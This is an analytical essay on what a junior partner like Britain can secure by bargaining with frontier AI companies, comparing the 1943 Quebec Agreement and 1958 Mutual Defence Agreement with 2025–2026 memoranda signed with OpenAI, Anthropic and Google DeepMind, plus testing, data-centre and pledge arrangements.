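# Bargaining with private AI companies instead of governments: what a junior partner can secure

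## The nuclear bargains between Britain and the United States

A junior partner is a state that depends on a stronger ally, or on that ally's companies, for a technology it cannot match alone. Britain was one in the nuclear age. It bargained with the US government, first for a part in building the atomic bomb and later for the information, materials and reactor technology that its own nuclear force needed. In artificial intelligence, the technology is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading ones belong to American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Governments that want to use these models, or test them before release, now sign agreements directly with the companies.

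It is unclear how much a junior partner can secure by bargaining with private AI companies, or whether a promise from Washington would serve it better. Two agreements between Britain and the United States, the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, offer a standard of comparison.

### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

Britain's atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, had been under way since 1941, and the American Manhattan Project since 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). On 19 August 1943, at a conference in Quebec, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to pool the two. The full text, in the Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), consists of a preamble and five clauses. In the preamble, the two leaders argued that sharing brains and resources would produce a weapon sooner, and that building large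 plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste money and material during the war. The plants would therefore be built in the United States, which would also bear most of the expense.

The leaders promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. This gave Britain, on paper, a veto over American use of the bomb, which was remarkable because Britain was not going to build the production plants.

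Britain and the United States next promised not to pass information about Tube Alloys to third parties without each other's consent. The promise protected the secret, but it covered even Britain's own discoveries, so Britain could not trade what it knew to another ally in return for help.

In return, Britain accepted in the fourth clause that the President would specify how the two countries dealt with any industrial or commercial advantages after the war, since the United States carried the heavy burden of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the President considered fair, just and "in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". If atomic energy became a major civil industry, Britain's place in it would depend on the President's judgment.

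In the last clause the leaders set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington to run the collaboration. Its American members were the Secretary of War and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and C. D. Howe represented Canada, which had not signed the agreement. Churchill had suggested Howe's seat. In a letter of the same day, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, he told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that Roosevelt had accepted the suggestion.

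The committee agreed the programme of work in the two countries, kept every part of the project under review, allocated scarce materials and equipment, and settled questions about what the agreement meant. It was "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement contains no voting rule, so the British members could not force a decision on the Americans.

The same clause set three levels of information exchange. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would share everything. Scientists working on the same part of the research would have "full and effective interchange". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, Britain got only a promise of ad hoc arrangements, each of which needed the committee's approval and had to help finish the project at the earliest moment. Britain's entitlement was therefore weakest for the knowledge it would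 most need if it ever wanted to make its own bomb.

The document ends with the word "Approved" and two signatures. Roosevelt did not seek the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty, so in American terms it is an executive agreement. It had no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal. It was also secret. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, lists the day of signature as the date of entry into force, but the published paper dates from 1954.

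This secrecy caused a practical problem with a companion document. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short note agreeing that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

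Cooperation shrank soon after the war, and the Quebec Agreement lasted until 7 January 1948. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by a State Department adviser, Arneson, describes the agreement's replacement, a *modus vivendi* (working arrangement) that the Combined Policy Committee recorded in its minutes. Britain lost its veto when the old agreement ended. The committee continued, with power to allocate uranium ore, consider general questions of cooperation and supervise the joint agency that bought the ore. The two countries would still share information in areas the committee chose, but only as far as each country's laws allowed. Arneson counted nine such areas and named American law as the reason Britain received less than it wanted.

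### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information with all foreign governments, including Britain's. *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how Congress loosened the restriction. In October 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, which committed Eisenhower to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's access depended on Congress because Eisenhower could not change the law himself. In 1958 Congress amended it to let the US government transfer weapons information and certain weapon components to foreign governments, and export reactors for naval propulsion. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it came into force a month later.

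Britain's position had also changed since 1943, when it contributed scientists and a research programme. By 1958 it had a working bomb. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee at its hearing *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024) that the two countries signed the agreement shortly after Britain had successfully tested a thermonuclear weapon, and that the whole arrangement rests on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power.

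The original *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) deals mainly with information. The two governments exchange classified information that they jointly judge necessary for defence planning, training, assessing an enemy's nuclear capability, and developing delivery systems and military reactors. For information on weapon design, the government that holds it decides, after consulting its ally, whether the ally needs it to improve its own weapons. The United States also agreed to authorise the sale to Britain of one complete submarine propulsion plant, with replacement fuel for ten years. Neither government may transfer an actual weapon, and neither may pass what it receives to another country without permission, a rule that continues the Quebec promise on disclosure.

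A year later, the Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1959) added Article III bis, which provides for transfers of materials. Under it, the United States transfers to Britain non-nuclear parts of weapons and nuclear material for weapons and military reactors. Britain transfers nuclear material and equipment to the United States for military purposes.

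These obligations allow the United States to decline a particular transfer without breaking the agreement. It "shall transfer" the goods, but in such quantities, at such times and on such terms "as may be agreed". A general provision at the start of the agreement also requires each government to cooperate only if it determines for itself that cooperation will promote its defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.

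Still, the exchange has been large and has favoured Britain. At the Lords hearing, Pitt-Rashid accepted that more materials and goods flow into the country than out of it. Pitt-Rashid also said that the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money over the decades, but declined to give a figure. The Ministry of Defence, in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, likewise credits the agreement with significantly reducing the cost of a deterrent that Britain still operates independently. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its type that the United States has with any country.

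Most of the agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both governments agree to end it. Either government can withdraw from the exchange of information on one year's notice, first after ten years and then at the end of any later five-year period. The transfers under Article III bis had a deadline, initially 31 December 1969, which the two governments had to keep extending. A minister's written answer in Hansard (1995) lists amendments that took effect in 1969, 1970, 1975, 1980, 1984 and 1994, each chiefly to extend that article. Two more, in 2004 and 2014, extended it to the end of 2024.

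Every extension also had to go through the legislatures. Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement* records that when Prime Minister Macmillan announced the 1959 amendment to the Commons, he explained that US law required the text to lie before Congress for sixty days before it could take effect.

The cycle of renewals ended with the amendment of 25 July 2024, which came into force that November. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) prints the old and new wording of one paragraph together, and the main change is the removal of the deadline. The U.S. Department of Energy, which counts ten amendments since 1958, concludes that the whole agreement is now enduring. This slightly overstates the change, because the amendment kept the existing termination paragraph and with it the right to withdraw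 from the exchange of information. Some peers disliked the change because Parliament would no longer have a regular occasion to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid had described some of the amendments as "housekeeping", but dropped the word after Lord Boateng objected to it.

### Why Britain did not bargain with the contractors

Private companies built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but because of the terms of their contracts, no company signed either agreement or had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee.

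DuPont, the chemical and explosives manufacturer, is the clearest case. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Energy Department, General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and soon began recruiting the firm to produce plutonium. DuPont hesitated because its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely and because the physics was far outside the company's experience. It accepted in December and built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and then the full-scale reactors and separation plants at Hanford, Washington.

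The US government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, because the company's leaders feared being accused of war profiteering again. The government owned all patent rights arising from the work and in return protected the company against any losses or liabilities.

The government sought to control inventions across the whole project. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the work, records that in the summer of 1942 the President directed that the project be controlled through patents as far as possible. Some early research contracts had let the contractor keep title to its inventions and gave the government only a licence. Officials renegotiated those contracts with retroactive effect and adopted a shorter clause that gave the government's contracting officer the sole power to decide whether to file for a patent and who would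 hold the rights. They varied the standard wording for some contractors, including DuPont and General Electric, though DuPont's patents still went to the government. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan District's patent office was administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts and had registered 5,600 inventions. The President's directive also covered the work of Union Carbide, which operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, where uranium was enriched.

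The companies still had some power. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work and got it. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford, and it held to that decision even when the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay. But a contractor's freedom to leave gives it leverage over its customer, and that would have been of little use to Britain. DuPont's engineers knew a great deal about making plutonium but had no right to share it with a British delegation, because the company did not own the inventions and the US government decided who could learn about the secret project.

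American firms did eventually supply Britain, on terms that the US government set. Under the 1958 agreement, the seller of the submarine plant was "a person", defined to include corporations, and the US government had to authorise the sale on conditions acceptable to itself. The 1959 amendment extended this principle to weapons manufacture. Britain must inform the US government before buying materials or components for atomic weapons from an American supplier, and the US government checks whether the purchase involves classified information and complies with American law. The United States must likewise inform the British government before buying from suppliers in Britain.

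The companies that make frontier models develop them as commercial products and sell access to customers in many countries. Because these companies own the models and can grant access themselves, a junior partner has a reason to approach them that Britain never had with DuPont.

### Five questions for any such bargain

The differences between the two nuclear agreements suggest what a junior partner should ask about any bargain, whether with a government or a company.

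1. Who are the parties? What matters is whether the party making the promise controls the thing it promises, and whether its successors will know about the promise and accept it. Roosevelt's signature bound a government whose later officials did not have a reliable copy of everything the President had signed.

2. What does each side promise? A specific item, such as one submarine propulsion plant, is worth more than an undertaking to supply whatever the parties may later agree. It also matters who decides whether the conditions for supply hold.

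3. What body administers the bargain? The Quebec Agreement had a standing committee with named members and a list of duties. The 1958 agreement has no equivalent in its text, and the governments work through whatever channels they have or later agree on.

4. What legal force does it have? The Quebec Agreement rested on the approval of two leaders, and Congress passed a restrictive law three years later. The 1958 agreement rests on a statute that Congress amended to permit it, and Britain registered it publicly with the United Nations, although it has a technical annex that is still classified.

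5. What happens on breach? Here the nuclear agreements offer surprisingly little. In 1943 the only recourse was the Combined Policy Committee, which could settle questions of interpretation but answered to the same two governments that were in dispute. The 1958 text had no procedure for disputes at all. The governments added one in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), and it consists of mutual consultation "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". They also agreed that if the agreement ever ends, the rules on secrecy, permitted use and intellectual property will continue to apply to whatever has already changed hands. Britain would keep the information and equipment it had received, under those restrictions, but it would have no court or arbitrator to ask for the rest.

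## What governments have signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Governments and AI companies usually record their agreements in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of shared intentions that the parties generally declare not legally binding. Britain signed separate MOUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. It also has MOUs with the chipmaker Nvidia and the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have signed similar documents. Governments also buy the companies' services, host their data centres and collect voluntary pledges from them.

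### Britain's three memoranda

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 13 February 2025. They agreed to explore how AI tools could help citizens find government information and services online. They also agreed to continue Anthropic's research with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, into what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose.

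The rest of the document lists areas to explore later, including scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups and universities. Anthropic's most concrete offer in that list is its Economic Index, data on how people use its models, which the government could use to study AI's effect on the economy.

Neither side promised to deliver anything by a particular date. The parties appear only as "Anthropic" and "the UK government", so it is unclear which legal entity in the Anthropic group made the promises. The MOU does not specify how long it lasts or how a party can leave. In its last paragraph, the parties declare it "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

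Kyle signed the second MOU five months later with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The published text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), has no signatures, but OpenAI's announcement names Kyle and Altman as the signatories. This MOU covers more areas of government than Anthropic's, with possible projects in justice, defence and security, and education technology.

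OpenAI's memorandum with DSIT is also more tentative than Anthropic's. OpenAI's (2025) announcement fairly describes the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". The word "may" introduces nearly every specific item, such as OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas that the British government designates for data centres. OpenAI and DSIT did agree, without a "may", to look for uses of AI models in government and business and for ways to build infrastructure, and to improve their understanding of the models' capabilities and risks. A new programme for sharing technical information with AISI is only a possibility. The memorandum again has no named legal entity, duration or exit clause, and its closing words on legal force are the same as Anthropic's.

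DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December, is longer and more exact. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, signed it with Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. It is the only one of the three that identifies both parties in legal terms: the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Britain's counterpart is therefore an American company, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

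Google's commitments on public services are loose. It may offer engineering help to departments, will explore a "Gemini for Government" package built on its Gemini models, and will try to develop a version of Gemini that follows England's national curriculum.

Its commitments on science are firmer. British researchers "will receive priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools, including four that are named: AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses; AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA; and WeatherNext, a forecasting system. Because these tools are named, a researcher who could not get one could at least point to the specific commitment that had not been met.

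On security, Google will exchange more technical information with AISI, including indicators that AI progress is accelerating, and will give it "priority technical access to its frontier models". This provision is the nearest equivalent to the information clauses of the nuclear agreements. The parties did not specify whom AISI has priority over, whether it gets a model before the public does, how many days it has for testing, or whether it may examine a version without the usual safeguards. The wording could mean pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release, or only a fast connection to a model already on sale.

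DSIT promised little in return. It will help identify priorities for scientific datasets, but it made no financial commitment. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for government contracts. Google presumably expects other benefits, such as a foothold in schools and government departments. Google also declared its support for the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, loosely tying its promises to diplomacy between the two governments. The MOU runs for 36 months from the last signature and has no procedure for leaving early.

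AISI signed a separate research MOU with Google DeepMind at the same time. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, joint publications and two initial research topics: AI's effect on the economy, and the monitoring of "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The institute mentions two years of earlier collaboration, including testing frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI were also working with AISI before they signed with DSIT, as their MOUs acknowledge. The 2025 documents therefore recorded Britain's existing testing relationships with these companies and, in Google's case, added a promise of priority.

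### The Quebec Agreement and the Google DeepMind memorandum compared

The Google DeepMind MOU is the most specific of the three, so it makes the fairest comparison with the wartime agreement. The table compares the two on the five questions.

| Question | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Google DeepMind MOU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the parties? | The US and British governments, through Roosevelt and Churchill | The British technology secretary, for the Crown, and Google LLC, through the head of Google DeepMind |
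| What does each side promise? | Both: to seek each other's consent before using the bomb on others or disclosing information, and to exchange research fully where their scientists work on the same part of it. Britain: to let the President decide on post-war commercial advantages | Google: priority access to frontier models for AISI and to scientific tools for researchers, and more information on capabilities and risks. DSIT: to collaborate, without money or preference in procurement |
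| What body administers it? | The Combined Policy Committee, with six named members | None |
| What legal force does it have? | Executive agreement without a Senate vote; no expiry date | Voluntary and expressly not legally binding; 36 months |
| What happens on breach? | The committee settles questions of interpretation, under the control of both governments | No provision |

To join the Manhattan Project, Britain gave up commercial rights and the freedom to share its own discoveries. It made no comparable concession in its 2025 agreements with AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reached agreements with three rival companies within ten months, and it remains free to sign the same terms with Google's competitors as it did with Google.

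Britain got correspondingly little in 2025. The MOU contains no equivalent of the wartime veto, so Britain has no say over when Google releases a model, who may buy it or what safeguards it carries. AISI can advise the company on its findings, but Google can ignore the advice without going against anything it signed.

The lack of such a committee may matter more in daily practice. In 1943, a British official who thought the Americans were withholding information could complain to the committee responsible for interpreting the agreement. If AISI and Google disagree about what "priority" requires, their staff must settle it themselves or raise it with Kendall's successors and Hassabis.

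The MOU is better in one respect, because anyone can read it on the government's website. A new minister or a new chief executive at Google DeepMind can check what their predecessor agreed to, while Roosevelt's successors could not count on knowing what he had agreed to.

### Agreements with testing institutes

Several governments besides Britain's have set up institutes to study the safety of AI models, and the companies have signed agreements with them. The agreements differ most in whether the institute can test a model or only discuss how testing should work.

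Japan's agreements are of the second kind. Its AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic PBC, the company's main legal entity, on 29 October 2025. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of their models. The institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) identifies the party as OpenAI OpCo, L.L.C., whereas Britain's MOU with OpenAI gives no such legal name. The aim is to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The institute's summaries of the two memoranda don't mention access to models.

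South Korea obtained more practical work. Its science ministry signed an MOU with Anthropic in June 2026, in the same week that Anthropic (2026) announced its Seoul office. According to DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*, the ministry plans to assess the safety and misuse of models in Korean and to run red-team evaluations of autonomous AI agents, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Korea's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic also agreed to work together to find software vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector.

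The Korean institute signed an MOU with OpenAI at almost the same time. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) reports that it covers safety assessments in high-risk sectors. A junior partner can sensibly ask for testing in its own language and industries, since an American company has less reason to do this unprompted and needs local expertise to do it well.

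Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and Kai Fong Chng, permanent secretary at Singapore's digital ministry, signed an MOU in October 2026 during the country's annual cybersecurity conference. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) describes plans for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, as well as skills training and data from the Economic Index. Anthropic did not commit a specific amount of money or number of jobs to the MOU or to the office it opened at the same time. In May, OpenAI had committed S$300 million (about US$235 million) and roughly 200 roles to an applied AI laboratory in Singapore.

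Constantin contrasts Singapore with the European Union, whose AI Office has a legal right to demand documents and can request access to frontier models. The office has still struggled to get access, including to Anthropic's Mythos model, even though Anthropic agreed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. What outside evaluators may publish about the models they examine is also unsettled, and Constantin cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over this.

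Australia's MOU with Anthropic covers more than testing, though safety appears early in the text. Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, and Amodei signed it on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026). It provides for technical exchanges about emerging capabilities and risks with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the work with the institute central to the MOU and wrote that it "will share our findings". The signed text has no such sentence, so anyone relying on the announcement would overestimate what Australia secured.

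The firmest promise in the Australian MOU is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data centres. The government ruled out preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and kept its freedom to make similar arrangements with other companies. The parties called the MOU a statement of intent that "is not intended to have legal effect".

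The British texts and the Australian one do not cover what a company owes if a testing institute loses its access, as AISI did in September 2026.

### Buying and using the models

A government that only wants to use a model can buy access like any other customer. OpenAI's announcement of its British MOU mentions a chatbot that officials had already built on the company's API, which lets outside software use its models. The chatbot advises small businesses using information from the government's website. OpenAI's technology also runs several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. One of them, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations, and DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* names GPT-4o as the model behind it. OpenAI also sold GPT-4o to businesses, so the British government got a useful product here but no earlier or deeper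 access than a private firm could buy.

The British MOUs leave purchasing to a separate process. In the Google DeepMind MOU, DSIT says it intends to conduct any future procurement under the applicable laws, and neither party has to pursue a commercial agreement.

*UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Anthropic's MOU led to the use of its models in a new government smartphone app. It also describes a July 2025 arrangement in which Google Cloud offered civil servants free training and began to supply its services across public institutions. A government source told the *Guardian* there was no public tender because no money was changing hands. A free service can still make a department reliant on its supplier, and a later tender would then favour the company whose tools the staff already know.

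Other governments have similar relationships. More than 1,500 engineers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, use Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to company figures reported by Constantin. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 that will apply AI to work ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state-owned fund. Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Indian government agencies on science and education during the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, Axios (2026) reported.

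Canada could turn to a domestic company, Cohere. *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced an MOU under which Cohere would help to build AI services for use inside the government and develop the country's wider AI industry. Britain also has an MOU with Cohere.

### Data centres

Through OpenAI for Countries, an extension of its Stargate plan for very large data centres, OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres on their own territory "in coordination with the US government". Host countries hope to gain local computing capacity and a closer relationship with the company, but hosting does not guarantee bargaining power. Three of the announced projects have gone very differently from one another.

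The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out plans for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to start running in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's sites in the United States. The other participants were the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The deal was not purely private. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government and thanked President Trump for making it possible.

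Construction has kept roughly to the schedule. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers install and test the systems, and that G42's data-centre company is preparing the next phase. This is the most advanced of the three projects, although the data centre is not yet working.

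In Norway, OpenAI's partners were companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a site with 230 megawatts of capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. Nscale, a data-centre firm, would design and build the site and own it jointly with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", one of the first customers for the computing capacity, and planned to take about half of it.

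OpenAI never completed that purchase. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional processors at the site near Narvik, which OpenAI had been expected to use, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI now plans to lease capacity there through Microsoft because it is cheaper. Norway still has the data centre but no longer has a direct arrangement with the company that makes the models.

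The British project followed from the July 2025 MOU. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it planned to "explore" taking up to 8,000 processors in the first quarter of 2026, and that this could grow to 31,000 later. Nscale would supply them at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. The company told reporters it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that the regulatory complaint was particularly about copyright, though wider uncertainties may also have played a part. OpenAI was also cutting spending before a public listing. It had only committed to exploring the investment, so the pause was consistent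 with both the MOU and the later announcement.

### Pledges to many governments

Companies have also made promises to several governments at once. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

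This is a stronger promise than any in the British MOUs, because it restricts what a company may do with its own product. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted parties such as their home governments. They also agreed to share some unpublished details with such parties. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. Britain and Korea hosted the summit, but the commitments gave neither a specific right to see those details.

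The summits were also the main occasion for holding companies to the pledges, but their focus has moved away from safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces the series from Bletchley Park in 2023 to Delhi in 2026 under the heading "From Safety to Impact". Axios also saw a continued shift in Delhi from safety towards business.

Canada has used a similar method nationally. In September 2026 nearly two dozen companies, again including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its principles for responsible data centres, which cover electricity and water use. The framework lacks binding definitions and penalties, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*.

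In a separate case, Canada asked OpenAI for its safety protocols after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, first announced that Canada's AI Safety Institute had obtained all of the protocols, then conceded later the same month that the process was unfinished, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. Solomon wanted to see the protocols before deciding on regulation, so the timing of the government's decision depended partly on how fast OpenAI cooperated.

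### Criticism of the British deals

The OpenAI MOU drew the most criticism in Britain. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reports that Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees about data security. Academics and MPs also objected that it had no legal means of enforcement, according to City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency*.

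Kirkwood mainly objects that the partnership would make the government dependent on OpenAI. The government presents it as a way to build "sovereign AI", but would do so with an American company's technology. Kirkwood expects OpenAI's involvement to favour start-ups that build on its models, and warns that regulators will find it harder to act against a supplier once public services rely on it. The Norwegian and British data-centre projects lend some support to the concern about dependence, since OpenAI changed its plans in both countries when its own finances required it.

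Other parts of Kirkwood's case are weaker. The OpenAI MOU gives the company no role in directing national AI strategy, although Kirkwood fears it will have one. The exchange of information about model risks is among the more valuable items on offer to a state that cannot build a frontier model itself, though Kirkwood dismisses it as a distraction from harms such as AI's effect on the climate. The fault in the MOU is that the parties only said they might expand this exchange.

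Ministers have mostly replied that the MOUs commit the country to very little. In August 2025 an MP asked how the government would protect public data under the OpenAI deal. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered in September that the MOU gave the company no access to such data and committed no public spending, according to Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025). His answer addresses the concern about data, but it is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim at the signing that the partnership would give Britain "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward".

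In March 2026 another question asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. Narayan replied that the MOUs supported cooperation with industry and referred the questioner to the published texts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those texts contain no measures of success, so Parliament cannot use them to judge whether a company has done what it offered.

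Parliament has no formal part in making the government's deals with AI companies. The government must present a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it, but it can sign an MOU with a company and publish it afterwards. The peers who complained in 2024 about losing their periodic reviews of the Mutual Defence Agreement had at least been able to examine the amendment that ended them. For the company deals, MPs rely on written questions and letters. In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to ask what the government had done about conflicts of interest before it let Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic.

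Narayan has also defended the government's relations with technology companies more generally. One question was whether DSIT had discussed the reach of American laws, such as the Cloud Act, with Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Narayan replied in a letter of 15 April 2026, reported by Computer Weekly, that technology companies "do not possess sovereign authority" and must obey British law when they operate in Britain. That is true, but American companies must also obey American law, and the question was about what happens when the American government uses it.

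In July, Onwurah's committee said Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies important to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. As evidence, it cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's.

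## Three views on whom a junior partner should bargain with

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and made an existing argument in allied countries more urgent. Some analysts want junior partners to bargain with the companies that own the models. Others want them to bargain with the US government, which can overrule those companies. A third group wants them to reduce their dependence on both through regulation at home, several suppliers and cooperation with other states.

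Most of these analysts write about "middle powers", meaning advanced economies that do not build their own frontier models. Few of the analysts hold one position in its pure form.

### Bargain with the companies

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the fullest case for bargaining with the companies, based on five premises.

1. A country needs the best models available, because its firms compete with American firms that use them and its security services face attackers whose models are nearly as good.
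2. These models will be scarce. Companies will hold back the dangerous ones, and each new user takes up computing capacity, so a willingness to pay will not guarantee access.
3. Deals with Washington are volatile, because the US government reopens them during disputes about other matters.
4. AI companies are short of electricity and data centres, and other countries can supply both.
5. A company with data centres abroad has a financial reason to keep its promises to the host country and to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

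Conclusion: a junior partner should offer the companies data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to their models.

Much of the argument depends on the need for the very best models. In the February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects AI to narrow the margins on which firms compete. High-frequency trading firms already spend heavily to gain microseconds. If other industries go the same way, a country with slightly worse models could see entire industries fall behind. Leicht admits that this is uncertain but thinks it likely enough that a responsible government should insure against it.

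A second essay, Leicht's *Cut Off*, is about scarcity. Leicht wrote it in May, after Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected organisations. A traditional software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, but an AI company needs scarce chips for every additional user, so a foreign customer with money may still have to wait behind American ones.

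Leicht's main example of Washington's volatility is the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI, Leicht recalled that American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. The deal then stalled. US policy on chip exports has been just as unsteady. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "inconsistent and mercurial", because President Trump scrapped his predecessor's export rule in May 2025 and then relaxed controls on certain advanced chips. But the British example also counts against the companies, because OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data centres four months after the dispute over food standards.

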